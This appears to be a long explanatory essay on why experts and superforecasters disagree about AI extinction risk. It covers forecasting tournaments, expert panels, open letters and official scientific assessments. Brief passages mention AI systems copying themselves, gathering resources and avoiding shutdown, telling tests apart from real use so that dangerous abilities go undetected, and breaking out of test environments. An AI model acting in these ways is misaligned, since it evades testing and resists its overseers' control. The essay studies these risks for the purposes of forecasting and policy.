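People who fill in a survey don't have to defend their answers to someone who disagrees. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, put specialists and skilled forecasters into the same online teams and rewarded them for persuading each other about the greatest dangers to humanity. The institute and its researcher Avital Morris later wrote that they had expected debate to bring the participants' probabilities closer together. But the two groups disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

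### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record in predicting short-term events. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Everybody first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The merged teams debated the questions again, and everyone submitted new forecasts.

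An ordinary forecasting tournament pays whoever turns out to be right, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers instead paid for good arguments, for correct forecasts of events that might come first, such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what the other participants would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) calls this last method reciprocal scoring. Because it rewards participants for coming closest to the others' typical answer, their best strategy is to estimate carefully if they expect the others to do so, but to repeat a mistake if they expect everyone else to make it.

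Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, in the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. That standard is hard to meet because people in bunkers or on remote islands could survive almost anything. It also excludes a future in which billions of people live on but permanently lose control to machines, though that too would be an existential catastrophe.

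### Why months of debate changed so little

The debate may have been too shallow. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most of the others, who complained that the tournament spread people's attention over 59 questions instead of concentrating it on a few, such as when AI would become dangerous. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the experts he met. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, but when the institute called back a few participants in May 2023, most stood by their forecasts.

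Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that disagreement may persist because people search for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will ever prove them wrong. This would help explain a stalemate that would be surprising among rational people, given Aumann's theorem. In support, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

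Both findings have innocent explanations. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that do not exist yet would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Anyone with an unusually high estimate will overestimate other people's if they assume others think as they do. The sceptics had just as little to fear from being wrong about 2100, so the same bias could have kept their forecasts low.

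The experts may also have been less independent than their number suggests. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Alexander noticed that the two groups gave similar answers when they had good historical data, for example on how much the planet would warm or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an attack by AI. This suggests that both groups could project a trend forward but had no shared method for forecasting when there was no trend to use.

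Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 33%, and he lowered it only to between 20% and 25% after seeing the results. As a compromise, he suggests that people in this position act on the experts' view but keep reporting their own, so that nobody counts the experts' opinion twice. Hinton's two estimates also avoid this double counting.

Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters. The superforecasters may have chosen AI because they thought it was the most neglected danger rather than the greatest, but they evidently did not think a 0.38% risk was small enough to ignore.

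### Eight weeks on a single question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, this time on AI alone. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and in the tournament all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

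The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views and looked for evidence that might change either of their minds. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

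Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

Even the concerned group's small move had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

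Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched the arguments that side had given. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless. This counts against Field's view that better explanation would make sceptical researchers more worried, although the study included only 11 sceptics, who were chosen for their scepticism. Undecided people might be easier to persuade.

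Perhaps people who understand an argument well enough to summarise it still need more time to agree with it. Nobody has tested whether the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says there is no evidence that they would have.

Scholars in other fields are also slow to change their minds in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% found the question complicated. Those scholars could at least run an experiment together, while the people arguing about AI had to look for events that might happen in the next few years.

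### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues worked with their participants to come up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions and studied four in depth. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

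One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned participants would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have gone through years of progress without developing these abilities. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

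Part of the reason is arithmetic. A rational person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So a sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

It is also hard for a crux to narrow a disagreement if both sides think it equally likely. Suppose a worrier at 20% and a sceptic at 1% both give some event a 50% chance. If it happens, they will move to 30% and 1.5%, and if it doesn't, to 10% and 0.5%. The gap between them will be either 28.5 or 9.5 points, which averages 19, the same as now. A question usually narrows the gap on average only if the two sides expect different answers, and the tournament had few such questions. As the institute and Morris point out, experts and superforecasters often made the same short-term forecasts but drew opposite conclusions about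 2100.

The two sides were also uncertain about different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment might reassure the concerned group without affecting the sceptics, who did not expect misalignment to kill everyone by 2100 anyway. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, though often debated, was a weak crux for both groups.

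Another informative question was whether other members of a forecaster's own group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think forecasters would take such changes as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That would be reasonable, but a few early changes of mind could then prompt many more, and the later ones would add little independent evidence.

### Agreement over a thousand years

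The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the population to misaligned AI, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of them would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups also gave similar chances, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100.

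The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed mainly about when machines would take over from people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could outperform people at office work for centuries before taking over, because it would lack physical abilities and a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

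The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The thousand-year question changed both the deadline and the list of disasters, so we can't tell how much each change mattered, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over centuries. When Rosenberg and colleagues kept the deadline of 2100 but asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the groups were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

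Several sceptics nevertheless objected to being called unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". These sceptics think the risk is too high to ignore, even though they do not think catastrophe is likely. Eight weeks of argument barely changed the probabilities, but the two sides may not need to agree on them to want similar precautions.

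### One panel, two futures

If the disagreement comes from different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive, a person's estimate of the danger should depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. The institute can check this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the general public.

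Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, in two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

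| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same people answered for both worlds, so the difference between the columns does not come from comparing optimists with pessimists. In their written reasons, panellists on both sides agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of catastrophe to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow world.

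The forecasts for 2100 are close to those from the tournament, in which superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only some of the gap between the two groups in the tournament. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the figure AI experts gave for extinction without that assumption. The rest of the gap must come from what people think will happen once powerful AI exists.

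Disagreement about the speed of AI progress cannot explain the most extreme views. Consider someone who accepts the median expert's figures for 2100 and considers no other scenarios. If they are 80% sure of rapid progress, their overall estimate is 8.4%, and if they are only 20% sure, it is 3.6%. Whatever they believe about speed, their estimate stays between 2% and 10%. To arrive at estimates outside that range, LeCun and Yampolskiy would have to dispute the figures in the table.

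### What "slow progress" means

Critics of the panel objected in November 2025 that its slow scenario is not slow. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that people only had to pick the scenario closest to what they expected, so anyone who expected very little progress could choose the slow one. He also said that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

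The reply addresses the charge that sceptics had no option that fit their view, but people may still take a scenario at the bottom of a list to be the least that could happen. The 2% shouldn't be read as a minimum either, because it is the median risk in a world with very useful AI, and experts might give a lower figure for a world in which progress stopped altogether.

A second objection led the institute to correct its wording. In an earlier wave, it had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute at first presented this as a 23% probability. Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

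This objection does not affect the catastrophe forecasts, because panellists made them assuming that one scenario or the other had come true. But the error means that multiplying the 10% by 23% would not show how much rapid progress adds to the experts' overall estimate of the risk.

### Whose forecasts have come true

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts, which include parts of the 59 main questions. The superforecasters did badly on AI, and the experts did less badly. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

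| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The results probably shared one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent pieces of evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence. Because of the shared cause, the fair figure is much closer to the ratio for a single result.

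The experts also overestimated progress in green technology. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be a field where progress was fast.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. This fits the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, although the same rule would have been badly wrong about AI.

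The institute then compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So far, then, the forecasters' track records don't help anyone decide whose long-run estimates to defer to. The result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of very rare events.

Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which group's forecast was better. Suppose an onlooker thinks the AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. Survival has a 97% chance under the first estimate and a 99.62% chance under the second, so seeing humanity survive should raise the onlooker's confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.7%.

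Short-term forecasts can still matter indirectly. The panel's experts think faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. If they are right, someone who has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress has a reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

### Superforecasters catch up

By 2026 superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel from April and May. One set of questions used METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the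 public 3 hours.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to those of the experts and superforecasters. With more than seven months of the year left, all three medians were probably too low. Superforecasters expected AI to reach the same success rate on eight-hour tasks in 2028, and experts expected it in 2030.

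In the summer of 2025, the panel had also asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Nine months later, the average expert had moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. Nobody had arranged a debate, so news about AI may have narrowed the disagreement, which months of argument had failed to do.

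People can agree that AI will be important without agreeing that it is dangerous. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. People can correct each other's expectations about how fast AI will progress every few months, when a new model appears, but they have no similar chance to correct expectations about extinction.

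### A lower bar for catastrophe

Newspaper coverage in June 2026 could easily have made experts seem far more alarmed than the panel's figures suggest. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland had asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were.

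The study used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025. In this method, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, though people can still move towards the average after seeing the summaries.

Its definition of a catastrophe was much broader than the one in the forecasting panels. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (about the cost of one very destructive hurricane), or a harm such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI only a 1% chance of killing 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2030, even with rapid progress.

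| Study | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Experts 10% if progress is rapid, 2% if slow |
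| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

The Delphi figures are also averages, while the others are medians, and a few very high estimates can raise an average a lot. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' initial average was 0.54%, more than five times their median.

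The 18 probabilities do not add up to an overall risk either. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they all described the same few disasters under different names. So it is hard to tell whether the Delphi specialists disagree with the expert panel, whose members gave no more than a one-in-four chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031.

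Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that people would regard a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That is a good argument for precautions against large accidents and attacks. The specialists thought that if governments and companies took reasonable, cost-effective measures, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall from 18 to five. They were not asked how many of those catastrophes humanity would fail to recover from.

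## Joint statements and official scientific assessments

People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still sign the same statement if it doesn't give a probability. Dan Hendrycks, who puts the chance of extinction above 80%, and Lila Ibrahim, who says only that it is "not zero", both signed the statement that Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published in May 2023. Official panels of scientists do something similar when they agree on the text of a whole report. The value of such an agreement depends partly on what people left out to reach it.

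### Three statements about AI

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors from Chinese universities. According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and leaders from Meta had not signed. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

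Anyone who signs this sentence accepts that the risk is too high to ignore, but doesn't have to give an estimate, a deadline, a cause or a remedy. It can be signed both by people who want to ban advanced AI and by people who want to build it quickly while paying for more safety research. The company heads who signed went on building more powerful systems, which the sentence doesn't forbid.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. More than 800 people signed at launch, and tens of thousands have signed since. Signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's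 national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that only employees of leading AI companies could sign, appeared on 28 July 2026 and soon had 1,171 signatures. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They do not use the word "extinction". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" this work. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

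| Statement | What signatories accept about the danger | What they ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction that deserves priority | Nothing specific | How large the risk is, and what to do about it |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | A ban with two conditions for lifting it | Who decides when the conditions are met |
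| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | AI progress may outrun human control | Tools for slowing down | Whether and when to use them |

### Reversing the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who want to restrict AI must first justify the restrictions. The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers instead, just as regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

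If experts such as Hinton and LeCun never agree, these two rules have opposite results. Companies may keep working towards superintelligence if the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions, but nobody may build it if the burden is on developers. Months of structured debate have hardly moved either side, so permanent disagreement is a realistic prospect, and the choice of rule could matter more than anything the experts discover.

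Someone would also have to decide what counts as a broad consensus under the rule. If 80% of researchers thought a design was safe, a company would probably call that broad, while Vickers would still want 95%. And if scientists' agreement were all that companies needed to enter an enormous market, companies would have a strong reason to fund and promote researchers who agreed. Opponents of AI would have a reason to withhold their agreement whatever the evidence. A consensus reached under such pressure would deserve the same suspicion as Miller's tobacco-funded research.

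Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, objected that enforcing the ban would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball also could not see how existing research would continue if developers had to prove safety first, and said that a simple "we shouldn't do this ever" would have bothered him less. That last remark surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he assumed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

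Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that a demand can come before its details, but the comparison also supports Ball's point. An inspector can see whether children are working in a factory, but nobody yet has an equally good way to tell whether a system in training will become superintelligent, or whether it would be safe if it did. Requiring proof of safety works only if there are tests that both sides trust.

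### How a signature creates common knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The two earlier statements were also explicitly intended to create common knowledge.

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI and another at Anthropic both privately think their companies may have to slow down together, but neither says so. They could learn from an anonymous poll that many of their rivals are worried, but the OpenAI researcher still wouldn't know whether the Anthropic researcher had seen the poll, or whom it was safe to approach. If both sign a public statement, each can find the other's name and knows that the other can do the same. Either can then suggest a meeting without much risk of looking foolish.

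Common knowledge may not be enough to make the companies slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Learning that a rival would like to slow down then gives a company no reason to do the same, and could even give it a reason to speed up. Common knowledge is enough only if each company would rather slow down when it expects the others to. The signatories don't seem to count on that. They mention "intense competitive pressure" and ask for technical and governance tools, which could let companies and countries check on one another instead of relying on goodwill.

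A public list is also less useful when some of the names are missing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from its launch day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signatories add to the total, but they don't help a colleague who wants to know whom to talk to.

### What signatures cannot show

A petition gives people no way to register disagreement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reproduces an early count comparing the number of signatures with the number of employees LinkedIn lists for each company.

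| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Nobody knows how many of the other 96% read the statement and rejected it, how many agreed but were afraid to sign, and how many, such as salespeople, never heard of it. Support in these companies could be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%. The head of an AI watchdog group told Fortune that the letter showed "strong consensus", and a signatory at Google DeepMind welcomed a "consensus across labs". They may be right, but a consensus requires a large majority, and a list of supporters can't show that there is one. Tegmark made the same mistake when he said of the statement on superintelligence that "experts want to ban it", though some very distinguished experts do. The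 London survey of AI researchers has faults, but it is better evidence of what the rest think because people could also give answers the organisers didn't want.

The signatures are also not independent. Nearly half of the launch-day signatories worked at Anthropic, which endorsed the letter and whose chief executive signed it. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By Goldman's test, an employee who signs because the boss did adds little evidence. At least five people, including Amodei and Schulman, signed both this letter and the 2023 statement, so adding the two lists together counts them twice. But signatories at AI companies earn their living from fast progress in AI, and asking for a way to slow it down goes against their interest. Their signatures are therefore more credible than those of people with nothing to lose, unless they expect regulation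 to hurt their competitors more.

A joint statement also conceals how strongly its signatories feel, because it shows only the least that they believe, and many believe a good deal more. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the cautious July statement because "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing any attempt to stop AI. Ball, who had objected to the statement on superintelligence, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing down, although he didn't know whether anyone would ever need one. Hubinger also signed, as did Coxon, six weeks before the resignation that made Coxon's fears famous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that another signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd".

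Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the letter too soft. He especially distrusted the phrase "address emerging risks", because a reader may think it means that engineers need time to stop AI agents from breaking out of their test environments, when a signatory may mean that AI could soon replicate itself, build its own factories and crush humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but considers this a strength. He thinks that far fewer people would have signed if the letter had said "stop", and that "pace" let people sign who only want to be prepared.

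News reports differed on what the letter meant. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a CNN news service report that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down at the moment, and quoted a policy expert who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". The letter's text supports Nolan's account, so someone who read only the ABC11 report would wrongly believe that more than a thousand AI workers had called for an immediate slowdown.

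Organisations can sign statements whose goals are hard to achieve together. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that, days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft led a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI signed that letter and also endorsed the one about pacing. The two positions are not contradictory, but it is hard to slow down a technology once anybody can download it. A government cannot tell from either letter which goal OpenAI would give up if it had to choose.

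Drafters of a joint statement can usually get more signatures by asking people to agree to less. The number of signatures therefore can't be interpreted without the text, and a very long list may mean that the statement claims very little. These statements do show that worry about losing control of AI is not limited to outsiders and eccentrics, but they can't show how many people worry or how much.

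### How the climate panel agrees on a text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has spent decades trying to avoid these problems. In the procedure Bommasani describes, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines, institutions and sexes. The authors meet repeatedly in working groups, where they argue until they have a wording that all of them can defend, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they write down how uncertain they are or describe the rival interpretations. Outside experts review each report several times, and the record includes comments from dissenting authors and reviewers.

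The authors express uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Any probability estimate, high or low, can therefore rest on strong or weak evidence.

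AI researchers could borrow these scales, but the likelihood terms would resolve little of their disagreement. An existential catastrophe is "unlikely" on LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, on Hinton's 10–20% and on Amodei's 10–25%. All three could sign a report that used this word, though LeCun sees almost no danger and Hinton and Amodei see far more than any engineer would accept in a bridge. "Exceptionally unlikely" would be more informative, but Hinton and Amodei would refuse to sign it. The confidence scale would be more useful, because both sides could agree that confidence in any of these figures is low.

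Each report also has a summary for policymakers, which governments review line by line. They can change the wording, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. After approving the summary, governments are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations. This gives the summary an authority that no open letter has, because diplomats can't easily dismiss a sentence their own government helped write.

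Critics of the climate panel, whom Bommasani cites, say that seeking consensus favours numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because people can agree on them, and pushes extreme possibilities into the background. In 2007, for example, the panel's numerical range for sea-level rise this century left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists could not yet model well. Someone who read only the numbers would have missed one of the most dangerous possibilities. Experts in a similar process for AI would probably agree on fraud and job losses long before extinction, since they disagree most about the extreme risks. If their summary hardly mentioned extinction, that might reflect the procedure more than the size of the danger.

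### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. Over 30 people wrote it, and more than 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel that commented on the draft.

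Unlike the climate panel's governments, these governments do not approve the text. The writers consider the comments they receive but have full control over the content. This protects the report from political bargaining, but it also means that a government can nominate an adviser and later ignore the report. The United States backed the first edition and declined to back the second. If every government's approval had been required, it might have blocked the report or insisted on weaker wording. Instead, the writers published without its backing, and the report lost the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

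The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell as well as Narayanan and Dietterich, and Kapoor was one of the writers. By Miller's standard of social diversity, this is a much better group than the signatories of any open letter. They could work together partly because of a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or supporting government, or even of Bengio, who chaired it. The contributors accept the report without necessarily believing all of it, so Kapoor's role as a writer is no evidence that he has changed his mind about extinction.

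Where experts disagree, official assessments can describe the range of possibilities without choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range covers every outcome, so it gives little help to a minister choosing a policy. Other findings are more definite. They report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before releasing a model. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still accept this finding, which affects whether anyone can show that a system is safe.

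### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They are to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reports. The 117 governments in favour, including Russia and China, agreed on who should assess AI but did not endorse any finding about it, since the panel had not yet made one.

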